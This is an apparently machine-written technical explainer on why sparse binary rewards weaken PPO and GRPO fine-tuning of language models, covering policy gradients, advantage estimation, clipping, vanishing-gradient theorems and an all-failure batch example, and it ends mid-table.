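# Sparse rewards in PPO fine-tuning of language models

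## How PPO trains a language model, and what a binary reward tells it

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a numerical score for it, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus (pre-training) and, in most cases, to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of the standard algorithms for this stage. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became a common way to train chat assistants using a score learned from human preferences.

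For mathematics, programming and similar work, the score now often comes from an automatic check that gives a binary reward: 1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong. On hard problems, nearly every answer may score 0. The reward is then sparse, and PPO has almost nothing to learn from until the model produces a right answer by chance. How serious this is, and what might help, depends on how PPO uses scores to update the model.

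Suppose a prompt asks for an expression that equals 24 and uses the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8 once each. One solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. The model writes its working and a final expression, and a small program called the checker returns 1 if the expression is correct and 0 if it isn't. An expression that equals 23 gets 0, and so does a page of gibberish. The checker can also miss errors in the working. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) prints two solutions to a junior olympiad problem that both end in the correct answer, 35. One contains faulty steps, but a check on the final answer gives both full credit.

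### From a score to a gradient

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one. The model is therefore a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ are its adjustable parameters. One complete output for one prompt is a trajectory, or rollout, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reward $R(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and trajectory $y$, arrives once the trajectory is complete. *ExpRL* (2026), a paper on preparing models for this kind of training, defines a binary reward as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, checked, for instance, by matching the answer against a stored string.

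Training aims to raise the average reward:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

For a binary reward this average is simply the success rate $p$, the probability that one trajectory for the prompt earns a 1.

The checker is an ordinary program, and no derivative passes through it. The token probabilities do have derivatives, though, and the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns the gradient of the average into a quantity that sampling can estimate. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through the steps and arrives at

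$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

This is the policy gradient. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled token more likely, and $R$ scales the step in that direction. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) observes that, apart from this weight, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training on text. When the weights are 0 and 1, the update trains the model to imitate its own successful trajectories, and the others contribute nothing.

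Gradient estimates from raw scores are noisy, and Lambert notes that the noise is worse when the scores are 0 or 1 than when they are close together. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, an expected reward, from the actual reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the output being scored, because the probabilities of all outputs sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. But it changes what each sample contributes to the gradient. If the model solves the puzzle a quarter of the time and $b=0.25$, a success has weight +0.75 and a failure −0.25, so failed trajectories now lower the probability of their own tokens.

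### Advantage, critic and the two settings of GAE

The advantage refines the same idea to single tokens. Write $s_t$ for the prompt plus everything written before token $t$, and $V(s_t)$ for the reward that the policy can expect from there on. The advantage of a token is the expected reward after choosing it, $Q(s_t,y_t)$, minus the expected reward before:

$$A(s_t,y_t)=Q(s_t,y_t)-V(s_t)$$

With a binary reward and no other terms, $V(s_t)$ is the chance that a partial answer will end in success, and the advantage is how much one token changes that chance. If the model writes "8 ÷ 8 = 1" and its chance of finishing correctly rises from 0.25 to 0.60, that step has an advantage of 0.35.

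The true $V$ is unknown, so PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate it. The critic is usually about as large as the policy. It outputs a prediction at every token and learns by minimizing the squared error $(V_\phi(s_t)-\hat R_t)^2$, where $\phi$ denotes the critic's parameters and $\hat R_t$ the reward that actually followed.

The algorithm must then decide how far to trust the critic. The standard answer is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots. It starts from the surprise at each step, the change in the critic's prediction plus any reward received there, and adds up the later surprises with shrinking weights:

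$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Both settings lie between 0 and 1. Gamma ($\gamma$) discounts later rewards. Lambda ($\lambda$) controls how much the estimate relies on the critic: at $\lambda=0$ it uses only the next prediction, and at $\lambda=1$ (with $\gamma=1$) it uses the actual final reward minus the critic's current prediction. Lowering either setting reduces noise but can bias the gradient. A gamma below 1 biases it however good the critic is, while a lambda below 1 biases it only when the critic is wrong. Lambert gives $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$ as common choices for language models.

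Imagine a successful answer to the puzzle that is only three tokens long, with $\gamma=1$. The advantages come out as follows.

| Token | Critic's prediction before the token | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At $\lambda=0$ the first token gets no credit, because the critic's prediction did not move. At $\lambda=1$ it shares fully in the success.

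The choice of $\lambda$ matters more in real trajectories, which run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. With $\lambda=0.95$, the final reward reaches a token 100 positions earlier with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, about 0.006. Nearly all the credit that token receives must come through the critic's predictions in between. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, notes that usually only the last token receives a score, which makes it harder to train a critic that is accurate at every token.

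### The clipped objective, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus

Sampling trajectories is expensive, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on each batch. With the plain policy gradient this often produces destructively large changes, according to Schulman and colleagues, and PPO's main contribution is a brake. Let $\rho_t$ be the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that generated the batch. PPO maximizes

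$$L^{\text{CLIP}}=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

where the clip function holds $\rho_t$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage and its probability has already risen by more than 20%, its gradient drops to zero. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage whose probability has already fallen by more than 20%. Everywhere else PPO takes an ordinary policy-gradient step, including where the policy has moved the wrong way and needs correcting.

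Clipping limits the relative change in a token's probability, so on one batch a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before its own gradient vanishes, while a token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. Clipping has no effect on the first step of each batch, because $\rho_t$ equals 1 there. Lambert reports that practitioners often take a single step per batch with language models, in which case clipping never has an effect.

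A different restraint, the KL penalty, charges the policy for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) In PPO it normally enters through the reward at each token:

$$r_t=R_t-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_t$ is the checker's score at the last token and zero before it, and $\beta$ scales the penalty for drift. The critic therefore learns to predict the score minus the drift penalties, which apply even when the score is 0.

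The last piece is the entropy bonus. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and PPO can reward the spread directly, in the words of the 2017 paper "to ensure sufficient exploration":

$$S(s_t)=-\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)$$

The full objective is $L^{\text{CLIP}}-c_1(V_\phi(s_t)-\hat R_t)^2+c_2\,S(s_t)$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ weight the value loss and the entropy bonus. The entropy bonus favors spreading probability across tokens, regardless of whether they are correct.

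Practitioners disagree about whether the KL penalty helps exploration. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that it does, because it acts like an entropy bonus and stops the policy from settling too early on one kind of answer. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration. Both can be right, because the penalty preserves whatever variety the starting model had but also discourages outputs that the starting model rarely produced. The penalty is also meant to keep the policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward model. That matters less when a checker does the scoring, and Lambert finds that many recent training recipes for reasoning switch the penalty off.

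### GRPO: the group as its own baseline

*DeepSeekMath* introduced a variant that drops the critic, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of $G$ trajectories for the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of trajectory $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

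Every token in the trajectory receives this value. The clipped objective is the same as in PPO. Developers who keep the KL penalty move it from the reward to the loss.

If one of eight attempts at the puzzle is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so there is no difference to learn from. Scoring these failures −1 instead of 0 would not help, because the mean would also fall by 1.

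### Delayed rewards and sparse rewards

The literature uses "sparse" in two senses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls rewards sparse because only the final answer receives a score. "Delayed" is the clearer word for this, since it describes where in the text the reward falls. In the second sense, which the following chapters use, a sparse reward is one that is zero on most trajectories.

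Delay and sparsity vary independently. If the model solves the puzzle nine times in ten, its reward is delayed but not sparse. If a checker read every line and gave the reward as soon as a valid expression appeared, the reward would not be delayed, but it would be sparse if such expressions almost never appeared. They also cause different problems. Delay creates what Schulman and colleagues in 2015 called the credit assignment problem, in which the algorithm must work out which of many earlier choices earned a reward. Critics and GAE are meant to address this. With a sparse reward, there is usually no success to assign credit for, and better credit assignment does not produce one.

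A learned preference score shows the difference well. Developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model $r$ so that the probability of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The reward model then assigns each finished text a single real number, which comes as late as the checker's verdict. But two different answers almost never get exactly the same number. Eight wrong attempts at the puzzle might score −3.1, −2.7, −2.9 and so on, and the least bad of them would still have a positive advantage, because only differences between scores matter. So when Zheng and colleagues write that PPO "suffers from sparse reward" in the setting of human preferences, they more plausibly mean that the reward is delayed than that it fails to distinguish between answers.

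A preference model gives the eight failures different scores, but the differences may reflect tone or length, which have little to do with reaching 24. The checker avoids that error but gives all eight the same score.

### Exploration starts from what the model already does

Exploration means sampling outputs that the current policy rarely produces, to find ones that earn a reward. In language-model training, it comes mainly from the randomness of sampling tokens. Developers can increase it by adding an entropy bonus or by raising the temperature, which flattens the token probabilities before each draw. Flattening helps only up to a point, because it also raises the probability of tokens that turn an answer into nonsense.

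*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) calls this kind of exploration passive. PPO samples from its current policy and has no mechanism for seeking novelty. The approach is workable only because of pre-training, since random strings of tokens would almost never solve the puzzle, while a pre-trained model at least writes arithmetic. Pre-training also means that the search begins with the kinds of answers the starting model already tends to write.

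Foster and colleagues make the dependence precise with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy gives an output and the probability that the starting model gives it:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

"Best" here means best after subtracting the KL penalty from the reward. Informally, the coefficient is the number of answers one must draw from the starting model to get a high reward by chance. For a single prompt with a binary reward and a weak penalty, it is roughly $1/p$, so a starting success rate $p$ of one in a thousand gives a coefficient of about a thousand.

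They prove that the number of samples an algorithm must draw from the model grows at least as fast as this coefficient, up to a ceiling set by the KL penalty. The bound applies even to algorithms that explore deliberately, which can need far fewer calls to the checker but must still draw that many samples. The proof assumes a simplified class of policies whose probabilities depend on a fixed set of features, so it does not directly apply to a full network, whose features change during training. A network can also improve on easier puzzles and carry some of that skill to harder ones, which raises $p$, but it still needs some successes to start. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes the same constraint in earlier methods that draw $k$ attempts per problem, which get no learning signal unless at least one of the $k$ succeeds under the starting model.

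## How the learning signal shrinks as success becomes rare

As successes become rarer, the expected gradient shrinks in proportion to the success rate. Many batches also contain no successes, so the gradient PPO computes from them is zero. A developer can scale up a small gradient, but scaling has no effect when the gradient is zero.

### The expected gradient is proportional to p

Write $g(x,y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the direction that makes a whole trajectory more likely. It is the sum of the token terms in the policy gradient. Statisticians call it the score function, a name that has nothing to do with the checker's score. For a single prompt the average reward is $p$, so the policy gradient is the gradient of $p$, and splitting the average into successes and failures gives

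$$\nabla_\theta p=\mathbb{E}[R\,g]=p\cdot\mathbb{E}[g\mid R=1]+(1-p)\cdot 0=p\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the average score function over successful trajectories. There is no approximation in this, and it holds for any differentiable policy that succeeds at least sometimes. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, prove that $\mu$ is also the gradient of $\log p$. It is the direction a developer would follow to maximize the likelihood of a correct answer, as in ordinary supervised training. Reinforcement learning follows the same direction, multiplied by $p$.

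Suppose success at the 24 puzzle depends on a single choice, which the model makes correctly with probability $p=\sigma(z)$ for one adjustable number $z$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.001 at $p=0.001$, which is about 250 times smaller. Raising $z$ increases $p$ in both cases.

A small gradient step of size $\eta$ raises $p$ by roughly $\eta\lVert\nabla p\rVert^2=\eta p^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. If the length of $\mu$ stays about constant, the number of steps needed to double $p$ grows as $1/p$, so doubling from 0.001 takes a hundred times as many steps as doubling from 0.1. A step along the gradient of $\log p$ instead raises $p$ by $\eta p\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, so doubling $p$ takes about the same number of steps from any small starting value.

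Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient, and failures still contribute little to it when success is rare. Since $g$ averages to zero over all trajectories, its average over failures is $-\frac{p}{1-p}\mu$. With the baseline set to $p$, successes contribute $p(1-p)\mu$ to the expected gradient and failures contribute $p^2\mu$. At $p=0.001$, failures make up 99.9% of trajectories but supply only 0.1% of the expected gradient. The update for a wrong answer lowers that answer's probability, but the freed probability goes mostly to other wrong answers.

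Real batches mix easy and hard prompts, and the factor $p$ weights each prompt's gradient by its success rate. If $\mu$ has similar length for both, a prompt that the model solves half the time contributes a gradient 500 times as large as one that it solves once in a thousand attempts. GRPO narrows this gap because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages in groups where success is rare. Tajwar and colleagues calculate that it multiplies the gradient of $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which would cut the ratio from 500 to about 32.

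However, that figure assumes very large groups. In a group of $G$ trajectories, the advantage of a lone success is at most $\sqrt{G-1}$. Computing the average for groups of eight gives a ratio of about 350, which is much closer to the plain policy gradient's ratio than to the one from the large-group formula.

Maximum likelihood would multiply the gradient by $1/p$, which would remove the imbalance. Tajwar and colleagues approximate this by dividing the sum of $g$ over a group's successes by the number of successes $K$ instead of the number of attempts $N$. They tested this on image classification, where exact maximum likelihood can be computed for comparison. When the starting success rate was low, the standard policy gradient made little progress even with many samples per image, while their method came close to exact maximum likelihood once it had enough samples. This is good evidence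 that the factor $p$ itself impairs learning. However, their estimate is also zero when no attempt in the group succeeds ($K=0$).

### Batches with no success in them

The chance that $N$ independent attempts include at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$. At $p=0.001$ and $N=1{,}024$ this is about 64%, so more than a third of such batches contain only failures. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts. In an all-fail batch, the estimate of $\mathbb{E}[R\,g]$ is exactly zero, whatever the true gradient is. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) conclude that if a model fails thousands of attempts at a task, training on outcome rewards will do nothing, because there are no successes to reinforce.

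GRPO applies a stricter test, since the group for each prompt must contain both a success and a failure. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability of that as

$$s(p;G)=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all $G$ attempts succeed and that all fail, assuming the attempts are independent. The share of informative groups peaks at $p=0.5$ and is close to $Gp$ when $p$ is small, so doubling a small group's size then roughly doubles that share. At $p=0.001$, the group size would have to be about 693 for half of all groups to be informative.

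| Success rate p | Batch of 1,024 contains a success | Group of 8 is informative | Most information from one attempt, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.7% | 0.08% | 0.0015 |
| 0.001 | 64% | 0.8% | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 7.7% | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 57% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 99% | 1 |

In a GRPO batch of 128 prompts with eight attempts each, all at $p=0.001$, on average one group is informative. The other 127 use computing time but contribute nothing to the reward part of the update.

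Even when a success turns up, the estimate is noisy. In a batch of 64 attempts at the same success rate, with no baseline, the estimated gradient is zero about 94% of the time. Nearly all the remaining batches contain a single success, which gives an estimate of $g/64$, almost 16 times the typical size of the true gradient. The estimates average out to the true gradient over many batches, but hardly any single batch comes close to it.

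Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, separates the noise into two parts. For the plain policy gradient without a baseline, the formula reduces to

$$\text{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\mu\mu^\top+\frac{p}{N}\,\Sigma$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how much $g$ varies from one successful trajectory to another. The first term comes from not knowing how many successes the batch will contain. The second comes from not knowing which successes they will be. A single correct answer has its own wording, detours and lucky guesses, and the update reinforces all of them along with the step that mattered.

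When $p$ is small, dividing by the squared size of the signal, $p^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, makes both terms roughly proportional to $1/(Np)$. The relative noise therefore depends on $Np$, the expected number of successes. With 1,024 attempts, the success count has a standard deviation of about 99% of its mean at $p=0.001$ and about 3% at $p=0.5$. If $p$ falls tenfold, a developer must draw ten times as many trajectories to keep the relative noise constant.

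### How much one pass-or-fail score can reveal

Information theory gives another way to measure the shortage. The most that one attempt's binary score can reveal is the entropy of the outcome,

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit at $p=0.5$ and about 0.011 bits at $p=0.001$. A success at that rate is a large surprise, worth about 10 bits, but it comes once in a thousand attempts. A failure is worth 0.0014 bits, because everyone expected it.

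*LoRA Without Regret*, a paper from the company Thinking Machines, uses a version of this argument to predict how much capacity reinforcement learning needs. It tests LoRA, a method that freezes the original network and trains a small set of added parameters. In one run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, the model could absorb at most about 320,000 bits, assuming one bit per attempt. The smallest LoRA setting for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters, and even that setting matched training of the full network in the company's reinforcement learning experiments. However, an attempt can carry a full bit only when the model solves the problem half the time. At $p=0.001$, the same 320,000 attempts would carry at most about 3,700 bits.

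Longer tasks yield fewer bits per token from a pass-or-fail score. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers tasks that take people about an hour and a half and that o3, an older OpenAI model, completes about half the time. Based on a guess that one attempt uses about a million output tokens, it puts the yield below one bit per million tokens. That is with a success rate near one half, which gives the most information per attempt; with attempts of the same length and $p=0.001$, the yield would be about a hundredth as large. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) also points out that generating text takes much more computation time than processing text that already exists.

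These figures are upper limits on how much information the scores contain, and they don't measure how useful that information is. A bit that distinguishes a working proof from a broken one may be more useful to a developer than many bits about the wording of web pages. Still, the limit holds for any method of updating the model that uses only the scores.

### The theorem of Razin and colleagues

The identity $\nabla p=p\mu$ is specific to binary rewards. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a more general result for any reward between −1 and 1. It bounds the expected gradient for a prompt by the standard deviation of its rewards, written STD:

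$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\rVert\le 6\,L\,\Gamma\cdot\text{STD}(r)^{2/3}$$

Here $V(x;\theta)$ is the average reward for prompt $x$, $L$ is the length of the output in tokens, and $\Gamma$ is the greatest sensitivity of the network's raw outputs to its parameters, over all partial outputs. The theorem assumes that the network turns its raw outputs into token probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do. It makes no assumption about the average reward, so if nearly all of a model's answers to a prompt receive the same mediocre reward, the gradient is close to zero even though the model could improve a lot.

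For a binary reward the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so when $p$ is small the bound falls roughly as $p^{1/3}$. The exact gradient falls much faster. Each token's contribution to $g$ has a length of at most $\sqrt2\,\Gamma$, which together with the identity gives

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta p\rVert\le\sqrt2\,L\,\Gamma\,p$$

At $p=0.001$, the general theorem bounds the gradient by about $0.6\,L\Gamma$, while the binary calculation bounds it by about $0.0014\,L\Gamma$, over 400 times less. The two results are consistent because the general bound is loose. It also understates how quickly the gradient shrinks. When $p$ falls eightfold, the $p^{1/3}$ factor in the bound only halves, but the gradient falls eightfold. The theorem is useful for rewards that the binary calculation does not cover, such as graded scores.

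PPO does not follow the plain gradient exactly, so Razin and colleagues add a proposition about its clipped objective:

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V_{\text{PPO}}\rVert\le 6\,L\,\Gamma\left(\text{STD}(r)^{2/3}+\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\,\text{TV}\right)$$

The extra term contains the clipping setting $\varepsilon$ and TV, the total variation distance between the current policy and the one that generated the batch (half the sum of the absolute differences in their output probabilities). At the first step on each batch, the two policies are the same, so TV is zero and PPO's bound equals the plain one. After that, the guarantee weakens quickly. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a TV of 0.01 adds 0.1 inside the brackets, as much as the reward term contributes at $p=0.001$.

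The proposition also describes a simplified PPO, which treats the whole output as one action and measures the advantage against the true average reward instead of a critic's imperfect estimate. It has no KL penalty or entropy bonus. The proposition therefore bounds only the part of the update that comes from the task reward, and a real PPO update can have other parts.

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because its gradient for an example answer $y^\star$ is $g(x,y^\star)$, with no factor of $p$. A correct answer therefore produces a full-sized update even if the model would almost never write it.

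### Why Adam does not rescue the hard prompts

Most developers train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by a running average of recent gradient magnitudes. If the gradient were uniformly 1,000 times smaller, Adam's steps would be about the same size. But Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, after the contributions of all the prompts are summed, so it doesn't correct for one prompt's gradient being much smaller than the others'. Razin and colleagues make this point about their own theorem, which concerns the gradient for each prompt separately.

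If half the prompts in a batch have $p=0.5$ and half have $p=0.001$, with $\mu$ of similar length for all of them, the hard half supplies about 0.2% of the total expected gradient. Adam may rescale the total, but the share stays at 0.2%, so the easier prompts determine where the parameters move. Razin and colleagues used Adam in their experiments and still found that training did little for prompts with low reward variation.

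When every prompt in the batch is hard, Adam can compensate for a small gradient if that gradient is exact. In practice, Adam uses a gradient estimated from samples, so it scales up the noise as much as the signal.

### Long solutions and the chain example

Long tasks easily produce low success rates. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently, then $p=0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. A model that is right 95% of the time at each of 100 steps completes the whole sequence about 0.6% of the time. With a score only at the end, the gradient for every step, including the first, is scaled by the probability of completing the whole sequence.

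Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, turned this into a theorem about a chain of $H+2$ positions. The system chooses among four actions at each position, only one of them leads toward the far end, and all the reward is there. If the policy gives that action a probability below 1/4 at every position, and no action has probability 0 or 1, then for long enough chains

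$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V\rVert\le(1/3)^{H/4}$$

For $H=1{,}000$ the bound is below $10^{-119}$. Yet the value of such a policy is lower than the best policy's by at least about one-eighth of the largest value any policy could have.

The theorem concerns exact gradients, so sampling error does not explain why they are small. Agarwal and colleagues remark that a sampled gradient would be zero and that even exact calculations might run into numerical problems. They also prove that many higher derivatives are exponentially small, which rules out methods that try to escape by using the curvature of the objective.

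The assumptions are unrealistic for a language model in some respects. The parameters here are the action probabilities themselves, with a separate set for each position, so learning at one position cannot help at another. A pre-trained model also picks an acceptable next token far more than a quarter of the time at most positions. The decline with chain length is still exponential, but it is much slower at 95% success per step than at 25%, so a chain must be longer to reach the same low value.

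This is also a limit on policy gradients and similar methods. Other algorithms can solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. Two older exploration algorithms, E³ and R-MAX, do this by tracking which positions they have explored well and heading for the others. This works when there are few positions. In text, each distinct beginning is its own position, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{50}$ possible beginnings of ten tokens, which is too many to track.

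Razin and colleagues distinguish their theorem from this one because theirs treats the whole output as a single action, with no chain of steps. For a binary reward on a long answer, both theorems describe the same shortage of learning signal. The length of the task makes $p$ small, which makes the gradient small.

### What the starting model must already cover

Agarwal and colleagues trace the difficulty to a ratio between how often the best policy visits each position and how often the current policy does. On the chain this ratio grows at least as fast as $4^H$. It is a close relative of the coverage coefficient of Foster and colleagues, whose lower bound on the number of samples comes from a concrete construction with a single prompt and one hidden good answer. An algorithm that does not check at least an eighth of all possible answers must draw a number of samples of at least the order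 of

$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C\right\}$$

where $C$ is the largest coverage coefficient that the problem allows, $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and $d$ is the number of features that determine the policy's probabilities. The reasoning is that the algorithm has two ways to find the hidden answer. It can keep sampling from the starting model, which takes about $C$ draws, or it can try out changed policies until one happens to point toward the answer, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with $d$.

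Each sampled answer also needs a score. Foster and colleagues cite a lower bound for online DPO, a simpler relative of PPO that also explores passively. The number of answers it must score also grows with the coverage coefficient, up to the limit set by the KL penalty. An algorithm that explores deliberately can work with a number of scores that grows only as $d^2$, however poor the coverage is. This assumes that the differences in reward between answers are a linear function of their features, so a wrong answer helps to locate the right one.

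A checker that returns 0 for every wrong answer may offer no such help. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study this harsher case. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, $N$ tokens long, with $k$ possible tokens at each position, and the reward is 1 only for a perfect match. If the starting model gives the correct response a probability of $\alpha$, a variant of policy gradient can bring the error down to $e$ with about

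$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{e}\right)$$

scored answers, leaving out logarithmic factors. The margin $m$ measures how clearly some ideal setting of the parameters would separate the right token from the wrong ones. For a starting probability of one in a thousand the cost is on the order of $1{,}000/m^2$, which is affordable unless the margin is tiny. The method keeps drawing answers for a prompt, up to a limit, until one succeeds, so a fixed number of attempts per prompt would do worse.

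If the starting model can only guess a response at random, choosing among $k$ tokens at each of $N$ positions, its probability $\alpha$ of producing that response is $k^{-N}$. With ten possible tokens and twenty positions, it would need $10^{20}$ attempts on average to produce it once.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu extend the result from single prompts to a collection by ranking the prompts by $\alpha$. Suppose the starting model gives the correct response a probability of at least 0.01 on 95% of prompts, and about one in a billion on the other 5%. Reducing the average error to just over 5% takes on the order of $100/m^2$ scored answers. Reducing it to 1% requires learning some of the hardest prompts, which takes on the order of a billion divided by $m^2$. They prove that no algorithm that uses only the starting model and the final scores can do much better in the worst case. Under these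 assumptions, a better baseline or advantage estimate cannot improve the rate, and PPO's clipping of the probability ratio does not remove the dependence on $\alpha$.

They also compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 500 mathematics problems. On most problems, the post-trained version was more likely to answer correctly. On the hardest ones, both versions had an estimated success probability of zero. These results fit the theory but support it only weakly, because a finite sample can give an estimate of zero even when the true probability is one in a million, and because the post-training included more than reinforcement learning.

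Like the bound of Foster and colleagues, these worst-case proofs assume fixed features. They also rely on prompts chosen so that progress on some helps little with others. Real problems overlap more, and experiments would have to measure how much training on easy ones raises $\alpha$ on hard ones.

Scoring partial answers removes the exponential growth in this theory. If a checker reports after each token whether the text so far matches the correct response, the model can find the tokens one at a time. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that the worst-case number of scored answers then grows roughly with $N\times k$ instead of $k^N$, which reduces $10^{20}$ to 200 in the example above, before the factor for the margin. Learning then depends on whether the starting model gives a reasonable probability to each next correct token, which is a much weaker requirement than producing the entire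 response.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proves an exponential gap between feedback at the end and feedback at every step, in a more general setting. It presents an algorithm that learns efficiently from final scores alone when the problem has good coverability, meaning that a single fixed dataset could represent everything the allowed policies might do. The guarantee concerns the number of samples, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu note that the algorithm's computing time is unclear.

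The step-by-step results assume a checker that is always right about whether a partial answer can still succeed. A programmer could write one for the 24 puzzle, since a short search shows whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. Usually no such test exists for a half-finished proof or program, so developers have to train a model to estimate whether it can still succeed.

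## What a PPO update contains when every score is zero

On hard tasks, every attempt fails in most small batches. The scores then give PPO nothing to learn from, but PPO still updates the model because the update also depends on the critic's predictions and, where developers use them, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus.

### Sixty-four failures

Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at a hard version of the 24 puzzle and all of them fail. With $\gamma=\lambda=1$ and no KL penalty, each token's advantage is the final score minus the critic's prediction, or $0-V(s_t)$. A perfect critic would predict almost 0, so the advantages would almost vanish, but a real critic makes errors. Suppose its predictions average 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.005. To simplify the arithmetic, let each trajectory have one prediction and one advantage. The raw advantages average −0.020, so PPO slightly lowers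 the probability of everything the model wrote.

Many PPO implementations first apply advantage normalization, which keeps the size of updates steady when rewards differ in scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$\tilde A=\frac{\hat A-\mu_A}{\sigma_A+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages in the batch, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Applied to the 64 failures, the formula gives these values:

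| Critic's prediction | Score | Raw advantage | Normalized advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0 | −0.010 | +2 |
| 0.015 | 0 | −0.015 | +1 |
| 0.020 | 0 | −0.020 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 0 | −0.025 | −1 |

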